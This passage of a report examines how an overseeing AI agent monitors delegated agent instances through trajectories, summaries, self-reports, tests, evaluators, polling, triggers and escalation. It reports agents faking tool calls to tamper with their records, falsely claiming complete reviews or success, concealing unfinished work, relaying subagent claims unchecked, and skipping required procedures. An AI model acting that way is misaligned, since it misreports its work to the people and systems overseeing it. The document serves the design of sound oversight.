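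Those judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. Canale and Soulis had five current models watch 87 runs, with one chance to intervene in each. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in one to eight of the 25 that were heading for success. The tasks and the question differ from Advani's, so the comparison is loose, but these results suggest that a model reading a trajectory can tell good runs from bad ones fairly well.

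The record can also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the instance should therefore write the record where the instance can't reach it.

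Some executives can also read an instance's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this white-box monitoring and cautions that the written reasoning doesn't always match the model's internal state. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

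### Summaries by another reader

If the executive can't read 1.2 million tokens, another model can read them and write a summary. The reading still costs money, but a cheaper model can do it, and the full text stays out of the executive's context window.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested how much such a summary loses when it is used to check stored trajectories against rules that an organisation might write later, such as a ban on emailing any address the user hadn't mentioned. A writer model with 12 billion parameters read each of 900 trajectories once, without knowing the rules, and produced a *ledger*, a factual account of each action with its targets, amounts and results. The researchers told it to leave out judgments so that a later reader couldn't copy them. A second copy of the same model then checked each rule against the ledger alone.

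The researchers sorted the rules into eight sets. On four sets, the same model was significantly more accurate when it read a ledger of about 1,100 tokens than when it reread the trajectory. There was no significant difference on the other four. On the rule about unmentioned email addresses, the model's AUROC was 0.840 with the ledger and 0.591 with the trajectory. A model with 31 billion parameters that read the trajectory got only 0.630.

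The summary beats the text it summarises probably in part because its writer has already sorted the facts. When the researchers had the rereading model list the relevant actions before answering, the ledger's lead on rules that combine several facts shrank to almost nothing (0.780 against 0.772). The larger model did better with the trajectory on rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts.

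Whether a ledger saves money depends on how often somebody uses it. It is cheaper than rereading once the number of checks k satisfies

k > c_W / (c_raw − c_ledger)

where c_W is the cost of writing the ledger, c_raw the cost of one check against the trajectory, and c_ledger the cost of one check against the ledger. On one of the benchmarks, SHADE-Arena, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens, a check against the trajectory 30,000, and a check against the ledger 2,100. The ratio is about 1.1, so the ledger pays for itself at the second check. Eight checks cost 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without.

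The ledgers did badly when a rule concerned what a message says, when agents that operate a computer screen produced long outputs, and when the ledger didn't record who had taken an action. The first weakness would matter in the shop's late-delivery run, where a ledger would probably have recorded correctly that the agent emailed the customer but left out the detail that made the email inadequate.

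Ordinary code can write a summary too. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that follows an agent's trajectory and keeps a running account of the goal, the current step, the files touched, the pending calls and the key facts. Because the program updates its account instead of starting again, an executive could consult it at any moment while the instance works. In the paper's test, Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions on 12 real sessions. It scored 0.87 out of 1 and read 57,000 tokens when given the program's account, compared with 0.48 and 779,000 tokens when given the last part of the raw record, up to a fixed limit.

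The accuracy figures overstate the program's benefit, since the researchers designed the questions around the fields it displays. They say that only the savings in tokens and cost should carry over, and only for questions the fields cover. The breakdown by question is still useful. Given the raw record, the model could usually name the user's latest request, which is near the end, but it scored between 0.13 and 0.20 when asked which files the agent had touched over the whole session. An executive that reads only the end of a trajectory will know what is happening now but very little about what happened earlier.

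Summaries may also hide trouble. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared ways of shortening a coding agent's own history. Agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash ran for an average of 52 turns when an LLM summarised the history, 50 when the history was left untouched and 44 when the software only hid old tool outputs. The paper suggests that the summaries masked signs of failure that would have made the agents stop sooner. This evidence is indirect, and with the smaller Qwen3-32B, hiding the outputs lengthened the runs instead. But the explanation fits how people summarise, since they easily turn five failed attempts into "tried several approaches".

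### The instance's own report

An instance can write a status report with almost no extra effort because it already has its work in context. The executive has to watch for reports that omit work already done and reports that claim work not yet done.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, measured both. They asked agents in τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They then compared each tag with the state of the environment. Four of the 11 models they ran on the full set of telecom tasks almost never included the tag.

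Among the models that did report, accuracy depended on the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before acting and at least 87% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. In the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags at that point named a stage the agent had already left. So when an executive reads "ready to act", the instance may already have changed a customer's account.

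GPT-6 Astra's tags, by contrast, were right 100% of the time in the middle of a task and 48.1% of the time at the end, after the researchers removed formatting that their software couldn't read. All its wrong tags at the end named an earlier stage, so an executive that relied on them would keep waiting for instances that had finished. Some of these errors may be due to the label "completed", which doesn't clearly fit tasks that should end with handing the customer over to a human.

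Waiting too long usually does less harm than accepting work that an instance hasn't done. In Advani's data, false successes made up between 45% and 48% of all failures in airline and retail tasks, but the share of success claims that are false is more relevant to an executive. Over all the τ²-bench tasks, Advani counted 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If the agents claimed success in all the real cases, about 7% of their claims were false. The share would be much higher on tasks where agents fail more often.

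Smyth and colleagues studied tasks where agents are more likely to cut corners. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. Each collection fitted in the models' context windows. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%).

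Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models in the same family weren't more honest about incomplete work. The scenarios were designed to require a lot of tedious reading, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, but an executive is likely to delegate that kind of reading.

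Planning agents for robots also report success when they have failed. In *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed a task in simulation reported at least some successes it hadn't achieved, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, though they didn't test this explanation. If the process that scores a model's work can't distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it, the model learns to produce convincing accounts, and admitting a gap may even lower its score.

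An executive could question the instance about its report. *IACT* (Lu, 2025), a white paper on a commercial agent system, describes an upper agent that can ask a lower one for clarification and corrections after it reports. The paper offers only qualitative evidence that this helps. The answers come from the same instance as the original report, so the most useful question is probably one whose answer the executive can check elsewhere, such as which line of which file supports a finding.

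### Watching the environment, and watching patterns

The executive can also check what the instance has changed without interrupting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this indirect monitoring, and list shared file systems, databases and version control as places to look. In the repair job, the changes to two files might take up a few hundred tokens, even though the instance read thousands of lines to make them.

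An instance can't make a refund appear in the database just by saying it issued one. Advani's telecom tasks suggest that checking the state independently makes a large difference. The simulated customer can do so in those tasks, and only 3% of failures were false successes. Advani says more environments of this kind are needed to establish that the independent check is the cause.

This source is limited because much of an instance's work doesn't change the environment. Opening a file doesn't change it, so an executive that watched only the file system couldn't have caught any of the false reviews that Smyth and colleagues found. They needed the tool calls to find them. When nothing is changing, the executive also can't tell whether an instance has spent an hour reading carefully or is stuck.

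Users of Anthropic's Research system complained that agents missed obvious information, and the developers couldn't tell whether the agents were searching badly, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Anthropic added tracing of every agent in production, which let its engineers find the causes. It monitors the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations.

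Anthropic doesn't list what it records, but the patterns presumably include which tools an agent calls and in what order, how many instances an executive starts, and where calls fail. Such data is compact and would reveal an instance that repeats the same search 30 times, but not the inadequate email to the shop's customer, because the pattern there was normal.

Patterns in an agent's actions can still give some evidence of its honesty. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, using only the sequence of calls to those apps and none of the agents' language. On tasks it hadn't seen, the classifier detected false claims of success with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best LLM judge. All the runs had failed, though, so the result mostly concerns telling false claims of success from admitted failures, while an executive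 needs to tell them from true claims.

### Accepting finished work

When an instance finishes, the executive has to decide whether to accept the result. It can judge much better if it set the criteria before the work began. Otherwise it tends to take its standard from the result itself. After watching several attempts fail, it may also lower its requirements without noticing, which Lu describes as a practical problem in systems that simply retry.

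In the *contract-first decomposition* proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, the executive delegates a subtask only if it has a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the executive divides the subtask further until each piece matches a check that somebody can run, such as a unit test or a formal proof. They also propose that the executive and the instance agree beforehand how often the instance reports and who may inspect its data.

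That works well for code and many office tasks, but less well for something like a research report. An executive can split the report into facts and check each one, but those checks won't show whether the report answers the question or has missed the most important source.

#### Tests

A test result is about the easiest evidence to get, provided that the executive's own software runs the test. If the instance runs the test and reports that it passed, the executive has only another self-report.

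The program that caught the bad email is a good model of a strict test. It compares refunds to the cent, cancellations, stock movements in each warehouse, and the recipient and required content of each email. Before using it, Canale and Soulis checked on 720 tasks that it always passed a correct solution and always failed an agent that did nothing. An executive can easily copy the second check by running its acceptance test before the instance starts, because a test that already passes at that point isn't testing the instance's work.

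The first half is harder. The shop's checker can be exact because the program that generates each task also has the right answer. An executive that already knew the right refund to the cent would not need an instance to work it out. But an executive can often test properties of an answer without knowing the answer, such as whether any customer gets back more than they paid.

An executive could check a review of files by planting a few known defects in a copy of the files and treating the review as unfinished if it misses them. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, models reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The executive would have to keep the instance from learning which defects were planted.

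#### A separate evaluator

For work that no test covers, the executive can ask another model to judge. Anthropic did this when it was developing the Research system. It gave an LLM judge a list of five criteria:

- whether the claims match the sources
- whether the cited sources are the ones that support the claims
- whether the answer covers everything the user asked for
- whether it relies on primary sources
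- whether the agent used its tools sensibly

Anthropic tried using a separate judge for each criterion, but a single judge that gave a score between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail grade agreed best with human judgment. It worked especially well when the question had a clear answer. The automated evaluation still missed that early versions of the agents chose websites built to rank high in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, which human testers noticed.

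Anthropic's good experience and Advani's poor results may differ because their judges had different tasks. Anthropic's judge compared a text with criteria, while Advani's judges had to infer from a transcript whether a database had ended up in the right state, which a single query to the database could have answered. So an evaluator should probably have its own read-only tools and instructions to check the environment before reading the instance's account.

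A fast filter can select the results that deserve that attention. For τ²-bench, Advani trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the trajectories, and it reached 0.83 on new tasks. Advani's detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best LLM judge for the same number of flagged runs, and ran about 3,300 times as fast. But they need labelled examples from the same kind of work, and Advani recommends them only for choosing what to examine.

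An agent can break procedure and still deliver a correct product. Advani cites Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method that detected breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. For instance, agents had skipped required checks or invented communications, and happened to reach the correct result. Neither a test of the final state nor an evaluator that reads only the product can catch this, so an executive that cares how the work is done needs at least a summary of the trajectory.

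### Monitoring along a chain

All this becomes harder when an instance delegates in turn. If agent A delegates a job to B, and B passes part of it to C, A often can't watch C. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about a future market in which agents from different companies hire one another, give several reasons: A has an agreement with B but none with C, B may keep its supplier secret, and the three may use different monitoring systems.

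They propose that B monitor C and report, for example, that the subtask is complete, has a quality score of 0.87 and took five hours of GPU time. B signs the report cryptographically and includes it in its own update to A. A then monitors how well B monitors C. The signature shows that the report came from B unaltered, but not that it is true, so A has to rely on a trusted third party that has certified B's monitoring.

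The compression also multiplies with each level of reporting. If B supervises the eight instances from the earlier example, B reads 12,000 tokens of reports on 1.2 million tokens of work. If B then sends A a report of 1,500 tokens, A reads one token for every 800 tokens of work. An error goes uncorrected if C leaves it out of its report, or if C reports it but B considers it minor.

Smyth and colleagues provide some evidence on how middle agents behave. They had six models review files, instructing them either to use subagents or to do all the work themselves. The models were more likely to open every file when they used subagents. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final response failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often with subagents than when they worked alone. Smyth and colleagues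 also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

When one company runs the system, most of the reasons for keeping A away from C disappear. The software can store every trajectory in one place and let A read C's, even if A normally reads only B's report. A could then spot-check B's claims about C against the record. IACT instead keeps each agent's execution log with that agent and passes up only a distilled result, so A has nothing to check B's report against.

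## When the executive looks

Good evidence is of little use if the executive reads it too late, but reading constantly is impractical. The executive has four basic schedules to choose from. It can look only when the instance returns. It can *poll*, or check at fixed intervals. It can set *triggers*, conditions such as an error message that make the software call it. Or it can rely on *escalation* and wait for the instance to ask for help.

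Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Continuous monitoring amounts to polling after every step, so it has no separate row in this table.

| Schedule | What calls the executive | Errors it catches well | Errors it misses or catches late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End only | The instance returns or hits a limit | Wrong results that a final test can detect | Missed deadlines, irreversible actions, and long stretches of work built on an early mistake |
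| Polling | A step counter or a clock | Loops and drift that show up in the record | Harm done between two checks, and errors the executive doesn't recognise |
| Triggers | A condition set in advance | Tool failures, exhausted budgets, repeated calls | Anything that nobody wrote a condition for |
| Escalation | A request from the instance | Missing tools, missing facts, ambiguous instructions | Errors the instance doesn't notice |

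Most of these would have missed the inadequate email in the simulated online shop. The email caused no error to set off a trigger, the agent had nothing to ask, and a polling executive would have seen a successful call in the log. A schedule only determines how early the executive can look more closely.

### Looking only at the end

Feng and colleagues calculate how long a problem has to wait under this schedule. Suppose an instance runs for H steps, and at some moment t a mismatch arises, meaning that the specification no longer fits the job. Every moment in the run is equally likely. The executive can't correct anything until the run ends, so the delay is H − t. This is d steps or less only if the mismatch arises in the last d steps of the run, which gives

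P(delay ≤ d) = d/H, for d ≤ H

In a run of H steps, the average delay is H/2. In a run of 50 steps, the average delay is 25 steps, and the chance of correcting the mismatch within five steps is 5/50, or 10%. In a run of 200 steps, that chance falls to 2.5%.

The formula doesn't include the executive's ability. A much better model in the same role would still have a 10% chance, because it has no turn until the instance returns. The executive can improve its chance by handing out shorter tasks, and runs of ten steps raise it to 50%. But Feng and colleagues assume that an instance needs some minimum number of steps, H_min, to do coherent work, so the chance can't exceed d/H_min.

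The assumption that a problem is equally likely to arise at any step is reasonable for a tool that breaks or a user who changes the request, but not for a mistake in the specification, which is there from the first step. The delay is then the whole run, and the chance of correcting the mistake within five steps of a 50-step run is zero. The formula also assumes that every run lasts H steps, but an instance that gets stuck and returns after 12 steps will get help much sooner.

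Delay matters most when the environment keeps changing while the agent works. Feng and colleagues ran many of their tests on GAIA2, a benchmark in which an assistant works in simulated apps for email, calendars and shopping while new messages arrive. In one task, the assistant had to email a client about a reservation. If she confirmed within three minutes, it had to book a cab and message a group of colleagues. AOrchestra's first instance sent the email, waited, and reported that no confirmation had come. A second instance checked the inbox and reported the same. The run failed because the system never booked the cab or messaged the group.

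In PORCHESTRA's run of the same task, the instance reported new messages to the executive as they came in. It found the client's confirmation and completed the remaining steps. This is a single pair of runs. Better timing might not have been enough for AOrchestra to succeed, since its second instance drew the wrong conclusion even after looking in the inbox.

### Polling at fixed intervals

An executive that polls has to weigh the work of checking against the work wasted while a mismatch goes uncorrected. The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration and measures work in ordinary instance steps. Let c be the work a check takes, p the chance that a mismatch arises in any one step, and w the work wasted for each step the mismatch goes uncorrected.

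If the executive looks every k steps, the checks cost c/k per step. By the argument above, with k in place of H, a mismatch waits k/2 steps on average for the next check. The waste per step is therefore pwk/2, and the total is

cost per step ≈ c/k + pwk/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to k, −c/k² + pw/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

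k = √(2c/(pw))

Suppose a check takes as much work as three steps (c = 3), a mismatch arises once in 50 steps on average (p = 0.02), and each uncorrected step is simply lost (w = 1). The best interval is then √300, or about 17 steps. If each uncorrected step does ten times as much damage (w = 10), perhaps because the instance is corrupting records that somebody must repair, the best interval is about 5 steps.

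With the first set of numbers, an instance that runs for 50 steps without a check wastes 25 steps on average. One check halfway through lowers the total to 15.5, counting the check itself. Two checks, at about steps 17 and 33, lower it to 14.3, but a third raises it to 15.3. By the same arithmetic, a single check in the middle lowers the total only if the run is longer than √(4c/(pw)), about 24 steps here. The executive should leave shorter runs alone, so AOrchestra's practice of waiting for the result may be right for short tasks.

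The executive needs only rough estimates of these numbers. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, so any interval from about 9 to 35 steps is tolerable in the first example. Because the best interval depends on a square root, misestimating p by a factor of four causes the same 25% increase.

The calculation assumes that mismatches arise at a constant rate and that the executive corrects each one as soon as it finds it. If several arise between checks, it adds up the waste from each, which overstates how much is wasted over long intervals. It also assumes that every check detects any mismatch present, never raises a false alarm, and doesn't disturb the instance.

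If each check detects a mismatch only half the time, the average wait grows from k/2 to 3k/2, and the best interval shrinks from 17 steps to 10. In general, if each check has a probability q of detecting the mismatch, the average wait is k(1/q − 1/2). This holds only if the checks are independent. An executive that shares the instance's blind spots will probably overlook the same mistake at every check, so checking more often would add work without helping much.

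False alarms and interruptions lengthen the best interval between checks because they add to c, the burden of each check. If they raise c from 3 to 12, the best interval doubles to about 35 steps.

How the executive reads also affects c. If it reads only the new part of the trajectory each time, the total amount of reading doesn't depend on the interval, so c should include only the fixed part of each check, such as loading the specification and the notes from last time. If it rereads the whole trajectory, c rises with each check, and the intervals should grow as the run goes on.

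The first check should usually come early, because mistakes in the specification are there from the start. If one specification in five is faulty and a faulty one makes every step useless, waiting until step 17 for the first check wastes 3.4 steps on average, compared with one step if the check comes at step 5.

The executive can also poll by the clock rather than by step count. An instance stuck in a tool call that never returns takes no further steps, so a check due "every 17 steps" would never happen. An executive that counts steps therefore needs a time limit as well.

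### Triggers

In most polls, the executive finds no new problem. With a mismatch rate of 2% per step and a poll every 17 steps, about seven polls in ten would turn up nothing new. A trigger is meant to avoid these empty polls by calling the executive only when something has happened.

Control engineers have studied the same choice as one between periodic and event-based sampling. A periodic controller measures a system at fixed times, while an event-based one samples it only when a measurement crosses a set limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, showed that event-based sampling performs better for some simple systems.

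In a textbook case, an error starts at zero and drifts at random, so its variance grows by 1 per unit of time. Each correction resets the error to zero. If corrections come every h units of time, the variance climbs from 0 to h between them and averages h/2.

Now suppose the corrections come only when x reaches a or −a. On average x takes time a² to get there, so setting a² = h gives the same number of corrections as before. The fourth power of x grows on average at a rate of 6x², so the squared error adds up to an average of a⁴/6 before each correction. Dividing by the average time a² gives an average squared error of a²/6, or h/6. This is a third of the earlier error for the same number of corrections, because no correction is made when x is near zero.

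The calculation assumes that a sensor can read x continuously without using any resources and that each correction is instant and exact. A thermometer comes close to such a sensor, but no comparable instrument measures how wrong an instance is. Even in control engineering the gain comes with a drawback, since event-based systems are much harder to analyse than periodic ones, as Åström and Bernhardsson (2003) note in *Systems with Lebesgue sampling*.

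For an executive, the nearest thing to a free sensor is a cheap program or a small model that reads the trajectory as it grows. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a design of this kind for agents that operate a computer screen. Such an agent would otherwise wait a fixed time after each action before looking at the screen again. In the new design, a *watcher* model answers set questions about the screen, such as whether a new dialog or an error has appeared, and gives a probability for each. While the agent is still reasoning about an earlier view of the screen, the software interrupts it at the first moment t when

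max p_q(t) ≥ θ

where p_q(t) is the probability of a yes to question q, and θ is a threshold. The watcher only reads the screen, and a fixed rule decides whether to interrupt. An engineer can therefore find out which question caused an interruption and adjust the threshold.

An executive could use the same arrangement, with questions about the trajectory instead of the screen. The questions would have to be reliable, because taking the maximum lets any one of them set off an alarm. If each of ten questions wrongly passes the threshold in 1% of steps, independently of the others, about 10% of steps produce a false alarm. A run of 50 steps would then have about five unnecessary interruptions, more than twice as many looks as the polling schedule needed.

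Error messages are the simplest triggers. MAS², one of the systems that Feng and colleagues compared with theirs, revises its plan when execution fails or resources run out. But an instance can go wrong without causing an error. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), a case study of one architecture, lists other signs a monitor could look for, including a task that drifts from its objective, stalls or retries in a loop. The monitor was only partly built, so the study can't establish how well these signs work. Ordinary code can probably detect a loop by counting near-identical calls, but detecting drift requires a model that understands the task.

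Every trigger also needs a backup, because when no alarm comes, the instance may be working well or may have failed in a way nobody foresaw. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* sets a maximum waiting time, after which the agent looks at the screen whatever the watcher reports. An executive can do the same by combining its triggers with infrequent polling.

Neither of them protects against a single irreversible action. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, deleting a database or executing a financial trade, need stricter controls than reversible ones. A trigger can provide that control only if it fires before the action. The software would hold the call until the executive approved it, which is hands-on control for that one action.

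### Escalation

The instance is often the first to meet a problem, because it is the one using the tools. PORCHESTRA lets it pause at any step and send the executive a message. Feng and colleagues give the message three parts:

- The *status* summarises what the instance has done so far, what it is unsure of and what is blocking it.
- The *request* names the change it wants, either to the task or to its context, tools or budget.
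- The *evidence* preserves the tool outputs that support the request.

In one run, an executive had to find which of 30 postal codes had the lowest property crime rate. It had collected 18 of the rates when it assigned the other 12 to an instance, but it didn't pass on the 18 values. After finishing its 12 queries, the instance told the executive that it couldn't confirm the lowest rate overall and asked for the earlier rates. It reported that the lowest rate in its own set was 12.17 and warned that relying on this figure could mean saving apartments in the wrong place. The executive sent the missing values, one of which was 3.44, and the instance finished the job correctly.

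The evidence seems to matter most. When Feng and colleagues removed one part of the message at a time, success on GAIA2 fell in every case, and it fell most without the evidence. They averaged each test over only two runs, but the result makes sense because, without the tool outputs, the executive has to rely on the instance's claim that a tool is missing or a search has failed. On GAIA, the instance's prompt therefore requires it to quote tool outputs verbatim and add no conclusions in the evidence section.

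The prompts also specify when an instance should contact the executive. In software repair, the instance must handle ordinary command errors and failed tests itself, because otherwise every failing test could interrupt the executive. On GAIA2, it must report any new notification before doing anything else that changes the apps. The GAIA2 rule is a trigger written as an instruction, and the software could enforce it by calling the executive whenever a notification arrives.

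The researchers estimate that, with DeepSeek-V3.2 running the instances, writing and handling escalation messages made up about 35% of PORCHESTRA's cost per task on GAIA and 9% on GAIA2. The difference illustrates that an executive can't set the cost of escalation in advance, because it controls how often it polls the instances but not how often they escalate.

### A test of the schedules

Feng and colleagues then replaced PORCHESTRA's escalation with other schedules on GAIA2. Gemini 3 Flash was the executive, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the instances. One variant called the executive only when an instance finished or hit an error. Three others called it every 5, 10 and 20 steps, respectively.

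The researchers randomly took tools away from instances during a run, so they knew when each problem began. With escalation, 92% of the cases recovered, after a mean delay of 1.67 steps. With polling, shorter intervals led to more recoveries and shorter delays but higher costs. By the k/2 rule, an executive would have to poll about every three steps to match escalation's delay, and recognise the problem at the first look each time.

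Polling had a more mixed effect on GAIA2's ordinary tasks. Shorter intervals helped on adaptability tasks, where the user or the environment changes something partway through, but could lower success on the benchmark as a whole. Adaptability tasks make up only a quarter of the 128 tasks, so losses on the other tasks can easily outweigh a gain there.

The researchers' explanation is that frequent polling breaks the continuity of the instance's work. Each poll in this experiment handed control to the executive, which then reconsidered the specification. For example, an instance might receive revised instructions after it has created a calendar event but before it has sent the matching email. It then has to work out which parts of the instructions it has already carried out, and it may create a second event or skip the email. When nothing in the task has changed, the interruption brings this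 risk without any benefit.

An executive that read the log while the instance kept working would avoid most of this disruption. The experiment didn't include such a variant, so it gives a reason to interrupt less often but doesn't show that an executive should look less often.

The triggers performed poorly because many situations that called for a change produced no explicit error. PORCHESTRA did better overall than all the variants, but its designers ran the comparison and used very simple triggers. Triggers that also detected loops and new notifications might have narrowed the gap.

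### When the instance doesn't ask

The delay of 1.67 steps probably understates how long escalation usually takes, because an instance that tries to use a missing tool will notice right away. Another recorded run shows how long escalation can take when the problem is less obvious. The instance had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. It could search the web and read current pages, but it had no tool for reading old versions of a page.

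The instance's second search returned a figure for 2024, an early sign of the problem. It then kept searching with different dates and keywords, and asked for access to old versions only at the 27th entry in its record. Its default budget was 30 steps. The executive gave it a tool for running code, and the instance found the answer with its next action. A poll at step 10 would have shown a row of similar failed searches, and a trigger that counted them could have fired sooner.

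That instance did ask in the end, but escalation can make up for a gap in the specification only if the instance can see the gap. In the run with the postal codes, the instance knew that something was missing because its brief mentioned that earlier queries had covered many of the codes. Without that remark, it could have reported 12.17 as the lowest rate and had no reason to doubt it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest two reasons why an instance might stay silent. Current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong. They are also inclined to please whoever gives the instructions, and may be reluctant to challenge or refuse a request. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the *authority gradient* in aviation, where a large difference in rank can keep a junior crew member from voicing a concern. They argue that agents should learn to recognise a request that is permitted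 but ambiguous in context, and to question it before going ahead. Feng and colleagues are more optimistic, but they claim only that strong models can "often" recognise when their strategy needs to change. They didn't train the instances to get better at this.

When an instance doesn't ask for help, that is fairly weak evidence that its work is going well. Suppose 20% of runs have a serious problem, and the instance asks for help in 60% of those runs and in none of the others. About 9% of the runs without a request still have a serious problem. If the instance asks in 90% of the troubled runs, the figure drops to about 2%. An executive can estimate these rates for its own instances by closely examining some of the runs without a request.

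Escalation still lets the executive poll less often. In the earlier example, a mismatch arose in 2% of steps. If the instances promptly report three-quarters of these, the executive has to find only the remaining 0.5% by polling, and the best interval doubles from 17 steps to about 35. However, these are the mismatches the instances failed to notice, and they are probably harder for the executive to spot too.

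### Watching several instances at once

The schedules also limit how many instances one executive can watch. In human organisations, *span of control* is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues note that the right number depends on the goal and the field, and that critical tasks may justify closer and more expensive oversight.

The polling example shows roughly how many instances an executive can watch. Suppose each check takes the executive as long as an instance takes to complete three steps. If it checks each instance every 17 steps, it can watch five, which takes up 15 of every 17 steps. A sixth would bring the total to 18, and the executive would fall further behind with each round. At the five-step interval for more damaging mistakes, it could watch only one. An executive with eight instances would need longer intervals, quicker checks or another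 executive to share the work.

Triggers and escalation take up less of the executive's time on average, but requests can arrive all at once. If eight instances depend on the same database and it goes down, all eight may ask for help within a few steps. At three steps per answer, the last one waits 21 steps before the executive reads its message. PORCHESTRA avoids the queue by running one instance at a time. Feng and colleagues chose this design partly because sequential baselines did better than the parallel one on the interactive tasks they studied. A parallel system could use ordinary software to group requests about the same failed tool, so that the executive deals with the fault only once.

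## When stepping in helps and when it harms

Whenever an executive looks at an instance's work, it has to decide whether to step in. A likely failure is a reason to step in only if the executive can make that failure less likely without unacceptable downsides.

### What an intervention is worth

Suppose two instances each have a 60% risk of failure. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and stepping in takes 0.05 off the score for the tokens it uses and the disruption it causes. One instance can't open a file it needs, and giving it access would cut its risk to 20%. The other is working from damaged data that nobody can restore, and the executive's best advice would cut its risk only to 58%.

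The *intervention value* is the expected result if the executive steps in, minus the expected result if it doesn't:

- For the instance with the locked file, it is (0.80 − 0.05) − 0.40 = 0.35.
- For the instance with the damaged data, it is (0.42 − 0.05) − 0.40 = −0.03.

Any threshold on risk treats these two alike, and it can also rank instances in the wrong order. If an instance has a 15% risk of failing and a short reminder would cut that to 2%, the intervention value is 0.08. The executive should help this instance and leave the one with the damaged data alone, even though the one with the damaged data is four times as likely to fail.

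A risk threshold is a tolerable rule as long as unnecessary interventions do little harm. If locked files and damaged data are equally common, an executive that can tell them apart gains 0.175 per instance on average, and one that steps in every time gains 0.16. The difference is small because useless advice does little harm in this example. If the advice instead confused an instance that had damaged data and raised its risk to 80%, stepping in every time would gain only 0.05.

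### The interruption theorem

Reinforcement learning offers a proof that stepping in can't hurt, under certain conditions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use the term *option* for a course of action that can last several steps. An option has three parts:

- The *initiation set* contains the states in which the option can start.
- The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.
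- The *termination condition* gives the probability of stopping in each state.

The option of opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. A delegated task has much the same parts. The executive starts the instance when the task is ready, the model and the specification shape the instance's actions, and the instance stops when it finishes or runs out of budget.

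The executive corresponds to a *policy over options*, which picks an option, waits until it ends, and picks another. Let Q(s, o) be the expected total reward from continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the expected total reward from choosing afresh in that state. Both assume that the same policy over options makes all the later choices. The interruption rule is to stop option o whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

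Sutton and colleagues show that following this rule can't lower the expected reward from any state, compared with letting every option run to its end. If an option might reach a state where the rule applies, the expected reward rises.

A single interruption leaves everything before it unchanged, and from then on the executive expects V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), so the total can't fall. The same reasoning applies to each later interruption. The executive doesn't have to take every opportunity to interrupt, because each one it takes is an improvement by itself.

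The proof assumes that switching carries no penalty. With the damaged data, continuing is worth 0.40 and stepping in is worth 0.42 before the penalty, so an executive following the rule steps in. The penalty of 0.05 then leaves it 0.03 worse off than if it had continued.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, deal with this by adding a *deliberation cost* η, which an agent pays each time it switches options. Their learning method makes an option more likely to stop only where

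Q(s, o) + η < V(s)

With η = 0.05, the executive leaves the damaged data alone because 0.45 is more than 0.42, but still helps with the locked file because 0.45 is less than 0.80.

The deliberation cost is also a reason to delegate in longer stretches. If an option continues after each step with probability κ, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward, the cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. Under hands-on control, the executive chooses again after every step, so κ = 0 and the cost is the full η. With κ = 0.9 and γ close to 1, it is about a tenth of that.

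The proof also assumes that Q and V are correct. Suppose continuing is really worth 0.60 and choosing afresh 0.50, but the executive underrates the instance's progress and values continuing at only 0.45, so it interrupts and loses 0.10. Frequent checks give it more chances to make this mistake. If each check independently has a 5% chance of such a misjudgment, an instance that is doing well has a 64% chance of at least one needless interruption in 20 checks.

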